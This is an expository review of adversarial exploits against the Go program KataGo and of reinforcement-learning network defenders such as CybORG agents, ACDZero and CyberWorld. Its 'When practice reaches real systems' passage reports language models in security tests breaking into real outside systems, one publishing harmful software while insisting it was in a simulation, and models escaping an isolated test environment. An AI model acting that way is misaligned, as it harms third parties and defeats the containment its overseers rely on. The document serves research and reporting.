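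Without any changes, the adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs it had never trained against, 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. For comparison, a member of the team calculated in the online discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the 250 best in the world.

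People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

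### Why self-play never found it

Wu offered an explanation in the same discussion. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and a player captures the group by filling the last one. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a long group's liberties, it could learn to pass subtotals from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for any group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the subtotals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the group as safe.

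The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. When Wu edited the misjudged positions to break the ring and kept everything else as similar as possible, the error consistently disappeared. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

Wu's explanation also relies on large rings of this kind being rare. He estimates that they occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the simple counting method is almost always right and a more complicated one would barely improve the training score.

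Self-play is unlikely to correct the error because both players share it. If the network rates a ring as safe, neither player has a reason to attack or defend it, so their games seldom contain the capture that would expose the error. The search uses the same network to suggest moves and judge results, so it rarely explores that capture either. Training against a frozen opponent removes this symmetry. The adversary learned from the results of its games, regardless of how KataGo evaluated the positions.

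### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which an attack of this kind was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and in one test it lost all 50 games even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits, still using a ring-based attack.

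In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. KataGo had by then received much more of the special training.

In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries.

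For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This network might avoid the error if Wu's explanation depended on passing messages between neighbours. They trained it from scratch by self-play, and it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move.

Every defended program lost to a newly trained adversary. Win rates depend heavily on how much the defender searches, so the table gives both.

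| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
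| Same program | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. Training this adversary took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's superhuman threshold at 64 visits.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096. But the repaired versions of KataGo did not learn the general idea. Each learned to deal with the rings it had seen and could still fail on a slightly different one, although to a human the rings built by the different adversaries are all much alike and equally easy to handle.

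The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which an agent meets only one opponent, which is equally strong and reasons the same way. Their transformer was much weaker than KataGo, though, and they acknowledge that a deeper one might do better. KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that analyses players' games, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but gives no results against ring attacks.

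Defending against a known attack took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a much larger collection of attacks. In the nine rounds, however, finding new attacks used 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that searches directly for situations where an agent plays badly, without training an opponent. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods from the other games, such as a population of opponents or the algorithm behind DeepNash. Nobody knows yet whether these would find the rings.

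Starting practice games from chosen positions is more complicated in games with hidden information. Unlike in Go, the value of a position in these games depends on what the players believe about each other, and starting them in the middle of a game can give them the wrong beliefs about how they got there. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) shows that such starts can make a learner much less exploitable for the same computation, but can also bias the equilibrium it learns. The paper proposes a way to reduce the bias.

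### Average strength and chosen positions

These weaknesses arguably matter little to most users. Wu told Scientific American, in *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". KataGo gives excellent advice to people studying their own games, and misjudging a ring of stones in one game in a thousand hardly affects its value to them. The same goes for YouTube's rate controller, because people do not make videos to confuse an encoder.

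KataGo is strong on average. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match with a two-stone head start in each game. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin had up to five hours for the deciding game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and most observers had still expected him to lose the match. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and building up territory, a very different approach from the adversary's.

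An average, however, depends on how often each situation occurs, and an opponent can change that. If KataGo lost every game with a large ring and won every other game, it would lose 0.1% of its games when rings appeared in one game in a thousand. Against an opponent who could bring about a ring in nearly every game, the same program would lose nearly every game.

Finding KataGo's weakness took a lot of computation. The adversary used about 14% as much as KataGo's training did, and it needed a copy of KataGo's network that it could query millions of times. One critic in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected to the claim that humans can beat the best Go programs, because a computer found the strategy. The essay's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with the win.

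The difficulty of finding a weakness the first time does little to protect a program, because later attackers can reuse what was found. Pelrine learned the method from game records, and it worked against programs whose networks he had never examined. KataGo was also easier to attack because it stayed the same from game to game. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while an attacker is still searching for a weakness, but they did not test this defence.

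## Attackers and defenders trained against each other in simulated networks

An intruder in a computer network can seek out the situations its defenders handle worst, much as the trained adversary did with KataGo. Reinforcement learning has become the main method in research on automatic network defence. Nobody can train an agent on live intrusions in a working network, so these agents practise almost entirely in simulated networks. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, knew of no defender in everyday use that had learned its responses this way.

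### What the defender sees and does

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A blue agent defends a network of hosts (computers and servers), a red agent tries to take the hosts over, and green agents imitate ordinary users.

The blue agent's observation is often a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each host that shows signs of a break-in. It comes from alerts, but ordinary users set off false alarms and the attacker may go unnoticed, so the problem is partially observable.

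Like a human security team, the defender can inspect a host, remove a harmful program, isolate the host from the rest of the network or restore it from a clean copy. It can also set up a decoy, a fake service that wastes the attacker's time. Most of these actions disrupt somebody's work, even when the alarm is false.

The reward has to balance that disruption against the damage from an attack. Hicks and colleagues give sample values of −2 for a compromised host, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose an alert points to one host, ten steps remain, and the defender must either restore the host now or leave it alone for the rest of the game. Leaving a compromised host loses 2 points a step, or 20 in all. Restoring it loses 1 point and forgoes the 0.1. Restoring is the better choice if the chance of a real break-in is above 1.1/20, or 5.5%. With one step left,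 the threshold is 55%. A defender trained on these numbers would restore hosts on very weak evidence early in a game, and a company might not want that.

One alternative is a sparse reward, which scores only a few important events. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that sparse rewards made training more reliable and produced defenders with less risky behaviour, as long as the rewards matched the real goal and the agent encountered them often. These defenders also used costly actions sparingly, although the reward did not penalise them. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge because it never reached a reward. Hicks and colleagues point out that network defence avoids this problem because each game starts with an uncompromised network, which is already the goal state.

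### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Much of this research uses CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, a simulator in which programs can attack or defend a network. It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, public competitions organised by TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the first challenge opened in August 2021 and two more followed in 2022.

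In the first challenge, the defender lost 10 points for every step that an operational server was compromised. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winning agent lost fewer than 10 points per game on average, even in 100-step games.

The second challenge, CAGE 2, had a network of 13 hosts in three parts, one of which contained a critical server. Defenders faced three scripted attackers. One knew the network and headed straight for the critical server, another explored and took over each part before moving on, and the third did nothing. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the entries from a team at Apple, one of which came second. The table shows total scores over games of 30, 50 and 100 steps. A perfect score is 0.

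| Defender | Total score |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | −3,112.2 |
| Only restores hosts, by a simple rule | −823.9 |
| Organisers' trained example | −95.5 |
| Apple's best entry, a vote among many trained policies | −57.1 |
| Winning entry, from Cardiff University | −54.6 |
| Apple's test agent with perfect information | −54.7 |

The test agent in the last row received no false or missing alerts and knew which attacker it faced. The best entries did about as well without these advantages. Wolk and colleagues suggest that the direct attacker was easy to anticipate because it followed a fixed path. If so, the challenge measured how well an agent had learned two scripts, and learning them is easier than defending against an attacker who adapts.

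The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, has several blue agents, each defending a different part of the network. The simulator generates a new layout for every game, with one to six servers and three to ten user computers in each part. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the best entry with a learned policy, which finished fifth overall, behind four entries that used hand-written rules.

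CAGE 4 scores are also hard to interpret. Rice and colleagues reran KEEP, one of the two learned defenders that researchers commonly use for comparison, and closely reproduced its published score (−191.3 against −193.7). But 41.4% of the lost points came from a one-point penalty for each order to restore a host, and the challenge's reward tables omit this penalty. The simulator also ignores any order to an agent that is still carrying out its previous action, but it deducts the point even when it ignores a restore order.

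Chance also affects the scores, because KEEP chooses its actions partly at random. Two runs of the same policy on the same test games differed by up to 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the leaderboard were 4.65 points apart. When Rice and colleagues replaced the standard attacker with one that concentrated on causing damage, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116.

### Simulation and emulation

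*Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of practice network. A simulated network is a program that stores the condition of each host and changes it according to rules. A successful attack changes an entry in the program's memory and involves no real software. An emulated network consists of virtual machines that run real software.

Emulation is more realistic but much slower. Wolk and colleagues cite an emulated network of only a few hosts in which one practice game took 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a million games played one after another would take 38 to 57 years.

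CybORG can support both simulation and emulation, according to *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025), but most research uses the simulation because it is fast. The paper also notes that CybORG's defender lacks some actions available to human defenders. Hicks and colleagues report that the designers of a newer simulator, Cyberwheel, first tried to extend the CAGE 2 version of CybORG but gave up, partly because that version had no emulated network to check the simulation against.

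### Hammar and Stadler's self-play experiment

The attackers in the CAGE challenges follow scripts. In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) trained the attacker as well as the defender, which to their knowledge nobody had done before in network security.

The simulated network has four machines: the attacker's computer, a server with valuable data and two machines between them. Each machine has a defence value for each of four abstract types of attack and a value for its ability to detect attacks. All values run from 0 to 9.

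In each round, the attacker either inspects a machine, which reveals its defences, or attacks it, which adds 1 to the attack value for the chosen type of attack. The attacker takes over the machine when the attack value exceeds the defence value. If an attack fails, the defender detects it with a probability of one-tenth of the detection value. The defender meanwhile raises one value on one machine by 1. The attacker wins by taking over the data server, and the defender wins by detecting the attacker. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1.

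Suppose a machine has a defence value of 1 against some type of attack and a detection value of 2. The attacker's first attempt raises the attack value to 1, which is not enough to succeed, and the defender detects it 20% of the time. A second attempt succeeds unless the defender has raised that defence to 2. The defender knows every defence value but cannot see the attacker's progress, so it has to guess where to use its rounds.

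Hammar and Stadler first trained each side against a fixed opponent. The attacker played a defender that always strengthened the weakest point, and the defender played an attacker that always pushed its strongest attack. Both learners improved quickly, and the attacker's policy settled after about 500 of 10,000 training updates. The learned policies were largely deterministic. The defender, for example, strengthened the data server, patched known weak spots and learned where its opponent would attack next.

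Then both sides learned at once, with some opponents drawn from a pool of earlier versions, as in AlphaGo's training. The experiments used three versions of the simulated network, all with poor detection.

| Network | Result when both sides learned |
|---|---|
| One weak spot on each machine | Settled after about 1,000 updates |
| A weak spot on only one of the two machines in between | Settled after about 1,000 updates |
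| Weak defences everywhere | Swings in the attacker's win rate that kept growing |

Hammar and Stadler think each side in the third network overreacted to the other's latest change, the same cycling that self-play can produce in rock-paper-scissors. Training against a pool of old opponents was not enough to stop it. The policies that did settle were random mixtures of several actions. An attacker who learns can find a way round a deterministic defence that works against a scripted attacker.

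A stable win rate shows only that neither side was still gaining on its training partners. Hammar and Stadler did not calculate exploitability or train a new attacker against the finished defender. KataGo's training was also stable, and researchers found its weakness only when they froze the program and trained an adversary against it.

Hammar and Stadler later simplified the problem in a 2022 paper by treating defence as optimal stopping, a standard problem in probability theory about choosing when to act. At each step, the defender can only "continue" (keep watching) or "stop" (intervene). According to Wolk and colleagues, this approach gives a game-theoretic solution that holds up better against attackers who adapt. However, the agent no longer works out which of many possible responses to use.

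### Measuring a network before simulating it

In the 2020 experiment, the researchers made up the rules of the game. More recent work from Stadler's group starts with measurements and has four steps:

1. Build an emulated copy of the network, then run both attacks and ordinary activity in it.
2. Record what the defender's monitoring tools show, and fit a statistical model to the records.
3. Train the defender in a fast simulator that uses this model.
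4. Put the trained defender into the emulated network and measure how well it does there.

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) applies the method to operational technology (OT), the computers that run industrial machinery. In the emulated plant, two controllers manage two water tanks, and staff supervise them from three other computers. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to disrupt the tanks. The defender can reset one of the supervisory computers, reset a tank's control process, reset everything or wait. It cannot see the attacker, only how many packets of data pass between parts of the network every 30 seconds, and ordinary work produces packets too.

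The score is a total of penalties, so lower is better. A disrupted tank adds 10 points per step, and resetting its control process adds 3. Resetting everything adds 12, which discourages the defender from doing it whenever it is unsure.

The researchers recorded 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or 14 days of traffic. A complete model would need the likely packet counts for every combination of the plant's condition and the defender's action. They estimated that this would take about 100 million measurements, or about a century at 30 seconds each. They therefore assumed that the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at that moment.

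Training took about an hour on a laptop processor. Each run covered 5 million steps, which would have taken almost five years in the emulated plant.

Because the defender can't observe the plant's full state, its best version keeps 500 guesses about that state. After each step, it updates the guesses with the model and gives more weight to those that fit the latest packet counts. If 350 of the 500 guesses have the attacker in control of a particular computer, the policy receives 0.7 as the probability. In simulation, this version did better than a hand-written rule and nearly as well as an ideal defender that saw everything. Versions that received only the latest one or four sets of packet counts did worse.

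In the emulated plant, the best version came close to the ideal defender's result, although it did somewhat worse than in simulation. Le and Stadler had expected the drop, because the policy was trained to suit the simulator, which is only an approximation.

| | Hammar and Stadler, 2020 | Le and Stadler, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the simulation | Invented | Written by hand, with observations fitted to 14 days of measurements |
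| Attacker | Scripted, then learning | Three scripted attackers, one of which changes its route after a reset |
| Did training settle? | Yes with a fixed opponent; in two of three networks when both sides learned | Yes |
| Final test | In the same simulation | In an emulated plant |

The newer study has a more realistic network but a more limited set of opponents. Its defender faced the same three kinds of attacker in training and in the test, so the result does not show how it would do against a new kind. The simulator's measurements also came from the emulated plant, and a real plant could differ from both. Le and Stadler plan to test the method on industrial equipment. They have not yet included safety rules, such as a ban on resetting a process at a dangerous moment.

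Other groups have worked on the same step. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes an emulated network that automatically generates its own simulator. Hicks and colleagues also cite a British defence programme that moved an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and real hardware, which had some success and took a great deal of engineering work.

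### Eleven common mistakes

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 security papers and found that researchers rarely take such care. They list 11 recurring pitfalls, from incomplete descriptions of the task to unrealistic assumptions about deployment. Two reviewers checked every paper independently and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was unclear. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. The table shows five of the most relevant pitfalls.

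| Pitfall | Clearly present | Partly present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No full evidence that training had settled | 42.4% | 28.8% | 71.2% |
| Too little analysis of differences between training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% | 66.7% |
| Missing or incomplete treatment of partial observability | 30.3% | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Missing or incomplete treatment of changing conditions | 34.9% | 19.7% | 54.6% |
| Oversimplified environment | 18.2% | 22.7% | 40.9% |

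The first row shows that 71% of the papers did not fully demonstrate that training had settled, though it may have done so in some of them. For changing conditions, the most common fault was to ignore that other parties change their behaviour, for example by assuming a fixed attacker.

McFadden and colleagues left out multi-agent work, which they regard as a separate field, so their percentages do not cover studies like Hammar and Stadler's or the teams of defenders in CAGE 4. Those studies can have the same faults. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a corrected version of its published procedure, the average scores ranged from −190 to −317, so a single training run could have produced either figure. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) also lists the gap between simulation and reality as a limitation of environments based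 on CybORG.

### Unfamiliar networks and attackers

A defender trained on one network against one attacker can fail after a small change. McFadden and colleagues tested this in a fast copy of CAGE 2, using its two scripted attackers. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Attacker in training | Score against the direct attacker | Score against the exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −19.0 | −104.1 |
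| Exploring | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| A mixture of both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

Training on the mixture helped against the attacker that each specialist had not met, but the specialists remained better at what they had practised.

A defender trained in the original simulator, where the defender always moves before the attacker, scored −17.2 there but −72.7 when the researchers let the attacker move first. Real networks have no turns, so a policy that relies on turn order has learned a quirk of the simulator.

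Wolk and colleagues changed the network instead. When they swapped two servers that ran different operating systems, the total score of their best entry fell from −57.1 to −172.3. The policy's input had a fixed place for each host, so the policy had learned facts about particular machines, including which decoys worked on them. Adding new routes through the network lowered the score only to −71.2. The graph-based entry in CAGE 4 avoids part of this problem because it represents the network as hosts and connections, so it can handle networks of different sizes.

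They also altered the exploring attacker so that it sometimes wasted turns on hosts it already controlled. Simple defenders did better against this weaker attacker, and the rule that only restores hosts improved from −192.6 to −175.2. Apple's best entry got worse, from −19.5 to −26.8, probably because the new attacker was unfamiliar and less predictable, and also tried to retake hosts it had lost. It still did far better than the simple rule, so its training was useful.

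### When practice reaches real systems

More realistic practice would reduce these problems, but it would also make mistakes more dangerous. An attack in CybORG cannot harm anyone, because it only changes numbers in a program. Emulated networks run real software, so safety depends on keeping them cut off from the outside world.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published an assessment of four incidents in which that separation failed. They happened during security tests, not training, and involved general-purpose language models, not defenders like those in CybORG. The instructions for each test described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access. A configuration error gave the models access, and they broke into real systems belonging to outside organisations.

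The models reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking and wrongly concluded that it was inside a copy of the internet, but it stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation.

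In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently believed that their targets were simulated. It now also attributes them to misaligned behaviour, because the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and pursued their task recklessly. To test this, the researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling a model that it is in a simulation is therefore not a reliable safeguard, and it may give the model a reason to ignore signs of real harm.

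Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. It has since hardened its training and testing environments, and outside partners must now meet set requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. But models can also break through existing barriers. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

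## Network defence with a learned model: ACDZero and CyberWorld

Most of the defenders in the previous section learned to react to what they observed, without looking ahead. Two systems from 2026 add a learned model of the network. ACDZero searches its model as MuZero does, and CyberWorld trains a policy inside its model, as Dreamer does. Both models have to predict the effects of an attacker the defender cannot see.

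### ACDZero: MuZero on a graph of computers

*ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of five agents to defend the network in CAGE 4. Like the competition entry KEEP, it turns each agent's observation into a graph. The points of the graph are hosts, subnets (sections of the network), ports and files. Each point includes facts such as a host's operating system or whether a port belongs to a decoy. The agents can send each other 8-bit messages, which the graph stores at the subnet points.

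ACDZero has the same three functions as MuZero. Its representation function $h$ is a graph neural network that combines each host's ports and files into a summary of that host, then passes the host summaries on to the subnets. The hidden state does not depend on the order or number of hosts. The dynamics function $g$ predicts how a defensive action, such as restoring a host, changes that state.

During training, each agent runs 16 simulations before it acts, using MuZero's selection formula. In a zone with 15 hosts, an agent can analyse, restore or place a decoy on any of them, which makes at least 45 options. Most options therefore never get a simulation, and the search depends heavily on which ones the policy ranks highly. MuZero also learned Ms. Pac-Man with fewer simulations than actions, so a small search can still be useful.

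Only the defender's actions form branches in ACDZero's tree. In AlphaZero's tree the two players alternate, so the search looks for the opponent's best reply. In ACDZero, the attacker, the ordinary users and the other four defenders are part of what $g$ predicts. No attacker learns or searches, although Li and colleagues describe the simulated games as self-play. The model predicts what the attacker in the training data tends to do next.

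As in AlphaZero, the visit counts from the search become training targets for a fast policy, a step called distillation. The loss adds the distillation error to the ordinary PPO loss and to the errors in predicted rewards and values:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{distill}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{value}}$$

After training, only the fast policy runs, as with YouTube's rate controller.

### ACDZero's scores and ablations

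Li and colleagues tested each defender in 100 games of 500 steps against the competition's standard scripted attacker. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Average score |
|---|---|
| DQN with fixed inputs | −606.2 |
| PPO with fixed inputs | −597.3 |
| Graph-based PPO (KEEP, the competition entry) | −193.7 |
| ACDZero without search | −193.7 |
| ACDZero with search but no distillation | −175.2 |
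| ACDZero without random noise at the root | −162.5 |
| ACDZero with a constant exploration weight $c$ | −158.9 |
| Full ACDZero | −150.0 |

The ACDZero paper reports a 29.2% improvement over KEEP. The gain is 43.65 points, which is about 29% of ACDZero's score but only 22.5% of KEEP's. Percentage changes are usually calculated relative to the baseline, here KEEP, and the paper does this when it reports that the spread of scores fell by 5.8%.

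Switching from fixed inputs to a graph improved the score by about 400 points, roughly nine times as much as adding search. ACDZero needed about 30,000 games to reach its final level, compared with 40,000 for KEEP. But each training step took 2.5 times as much computation, so by these figures its total computation was nearly twice KEEP's.

In the ablations, search helped mainly by training the policy. Using search only to choose actions gained 18 points, and distilling it into the policy gained another 25. Hamrick and colleagues likewise found that most of MuZero's benefit from search comes during training.

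The smaller differences between versions of ACDZero are probably due to chance. ACDZero's exploration weight uses MuZero's constants, and under MuZero's formula it starts at 1.25 and rises by less than 0.001 over 16 simulations. The version with a constant weight is therefore practically the same program, yet it scored 8.9 points worse. The 12.4-point difference attributed to the noise at the root is not much larger.

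Rice and colleagues, who audited CAGE 4 scores, found further reasons for caution:

- KEEP's average in the ACDZero paper equals the competition leaderboard's figure to the last digit, and its reported spread between games, 21, is about a third of what they measured (49 to 83).
- The row without search has exactly the same average and spread as KEEP. If Li and colleagues reused KEEP's result there, the ablation does not separate search from any other difference between the two programs.
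- The paper reports that 71% of ACDZero's recovery actions were correct, against 61% for KEEP, but does not define "correct". Rice and colleagues scored KEEP's restore actions at 45.6% when the host had to be compromised at the time, and at 71.6% when an earlier alert about it was enough.
- The paper gives no count of restore orders, each of which costs a point. Fewer restores accounted for 40 of the 51 points by which H-MARL Expert, the other common reference defender, beat KEEP in their tests.

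ACDZero did report better results than KEEP on measures other than the score. Attackers completed 1.28 damaging actions per game against ACDZero, compared with 2.45 against KEEP, and the average time to recover a host was 46.2 steps instead of 58.7. This suggests a real improvement, but confirming it would require running both defenders under the same conditions.

ACDZero was not the strongest defender either. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) introduced H-MARL, which uses expert knowledge to divide the defence into sub-tasks and trains a policy for each. The Expert version of H-MARL scored −129.5, and the competition's winning entry scored −113.8. Li and colleagues did not compare ACDZero with H-MARL or the winning entry.

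Tree search can also work without a learned model. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) describes a planner for the earlier, smaller CAGE 2 network. The planner's designers specified which parts of the network affect which others, and the search uses this structure to discard pointless branches. The paper proves that the method converges on an optimal strategy for its formal model of the game, and reports that it needs about a hundredth of the computation of earlier methods. However, somebody has to write the model, a step the paper describes as a target for automation.

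### What stays the same when the attacker changes

ACDZero's model learned from games against one scripted attacker, so its predictions combine facts about the network with that attacker's habits. Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *CyberWorld*, separate the two in theory. The network's mechanisms include its protocols, its services and the way its decoys work. They constrain every attacker and change slowly. The attacker's strategy can change from one campaign to the next. In simplified notation, the probability that the network moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after the defender's action $a$ is

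$$P_c(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} P_{\text{mech}}(s' \mid s, a, b)\;\pi_c(b),$$

where $b$ is an action the attacker might take, and $\pi_c(b)$ is how likely an attacker with strategy $c$ is to take it.

Suppose 80% of attackers reach a decoy, and it catches 90% of those who do. It then catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all attackers. If only 20% of a second, more careful group reach it, the rate drops to 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. A model that has learned only the 72% figure will greatly overestimate the decoy's effect on the second group. A model that stores the two factors separately can keep the 90% and has to relearn only how often attackers reach the decoy.

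Learning the factors separately is difficult because the defender does not see what the attacker does. A decoy could have a capture rate of 72% because 80% of attackers visit it and it catches 90% of them, or because 90% visit and it catches 80%. The data also cover only the actions that past attackers took. If a new attacker uses an unfamiliar technique, the model has to learn a new mechanism as well as a new strategy.

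CyberWorld does not learn the two factors as separate modules, as Masukawa and colleagues state in an appendix. Their theorem concerns an idealised model that does. It limits the error in the model's estimate of a policy's value:

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(\varepsilon_{\text{mech}} + \varepsilon_{\text{strat}})$$

$\varepsilon_{\text{mech}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{strat}}$ are the largest errors in the predicted probabilities for the mechanisms and for the strategy, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. Better knowledge of the mechanisms lowers the error for every attacker. However, the bound is far too loose to be a useful guarantee. With the paper's values, $\gamma = 0.997$ and $R_{\max} = 5{,}000$, the fraction is about 1.1 billion. Even with a combined error of one in a million, the bound allows a mistake of 1,100 points,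 about as much as CyberWorld typically scored in its best setting.

### CyberWorld: practice in imagined attacks

CyberWorld runs in CyberWheel, a simulator in which a single defender places and removes decoys. The defender sees alerts and the state of its own machines, but not the attacker's position. It earns points when the attacker touches a decoy and loses many points when it exceeds the limit on decoys.

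Training starts with 50 games of random play. The agent then plays one game at a time, and after each game it updates its model 32 times and its policy 32 times. As in DreamerV3, the agent trains its policy only inside the model, 15 steps at a time. The full budget on the smallest network was 52,500 simulator steps, or 1,050 games of 50 steps.

Masukawa and colleagues changed two parts of Dreamer's loss to suit network data. Most hosts look the same from one step to the next, so a model can score well by predicting that nothing will change. The new loss therefore gives five times as much weight to details that change. Large rewards and penalties are also rare, so the loss gives the steps that contain them as much weight as all the other steps combined.

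The benchmark was a simple rule that places decoys and then stops. The researchers counted the simulator steps until a learner's average over ten games first beat this rule. They trained separately against each of four scripted attackers, with three runs per attacker, and left out three other attackers because the rule scored zero against them. The table shows the results on a network of 15 hosts and, where some runs failed, gives the number that succeeded. "PPO with a graph encoder" used the same graph input as this version of CyberWorld, but no world model.

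| Attacker | Standard PPO | PPO with a graph encoder | CyberWorld with a graph encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes servers down | 3.08 million (1 of 3) | 25,875 (2 of 3) | 3,600 |
| Takes servers down, following the network's layout | 2.31 million (2 of 3) | 4,017 | 5,525 (2 of 3) |
| Steals data | 2.63 million (2 of 3) | 11,367 | 4,600 |
| Steals data, following the network's layout | Never (0 of 3) | 9,117 | 15,750 |

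Against the first attacker, CyberWorld beat the rule after 72 games, including the 50 random ones. Standard PPO needed more than 60,000 games in its only successful run.

PPO with the graph encoder was also fast, and it passed the rule before CyberWorld against two of the attackers. The world model therefore does not explain most of the speed-up over standard PPO. Its clearest advantage came afterwards:

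| Attacker | Later games above the rule: PPO with graph / CyberWorld | Typical late score: PPO with graph / CyberWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Takes servers down | 28% / 49% | −3,700 / 1,181 |
| Takes servers down, following the layout | 23% / 30% | −3,700 / 388 |
| Steals data | 12% / 32% | 0 / 190 |
| Steals data, following the layout | 17% / 37% | 0 / −4 |

PPO with the graph encoder kept placing decoys beyond the limit. Late in training, it incurred more than two penalties per game against the two attackers that take servers down. CyberWorld mostly learned to avoid the penalty, but it also scored above the rule in fewer than half of its later games. Against the last attacker, its typical score ended close to zero, the score for doing nothing. Reaching the benchmark early therefore doesn't show that a method has learned a dependable defence. Standard PPO, after its much longer training, scored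 above the rule in 39% to 56% of later games against the three attackers where it succeeded.

CyberWorld's advantage over standard PPO also varies with the size of the network. At 15 hosts, PPO needed about 400 to 850 times as many steps as CyberWorld where both succeeded. At 50 hosts, it needed about 15 times as many against the attacker that takes servers down and 24 times as many against the one that steals data. PPO never succeeded against the other two attackers at that size.

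With 100 hosts, the graph version of CyberWorld and a version that used a list of hosts instead of a graph each passed the rule in only 4 of 12 runs. Games on this network are longer, so the same budget covered only 157 of them, and scores were still rising when training stopped. Masukawa and colleagues report that the number of games needed stays roughly constant as the network grows, but they count only successful runs, which excludes most of the runs at 100 hosts.

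The researchers tested the model by letting it observe the opening steps of a game and then predict the rest from the defender's actions alone. It reproduced the general condition of the hosts, but it often failed to predict alerts on newly attacked hosts or predicted a reward near zero when the attacker touched a decoy. These events depend on the attacker's hidden progress and matter most to a defender. The policy could still beat the rule, just as MuZero could play Breakout well even though the decoder left out the ball.

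### Planning without a simulator, practising with one

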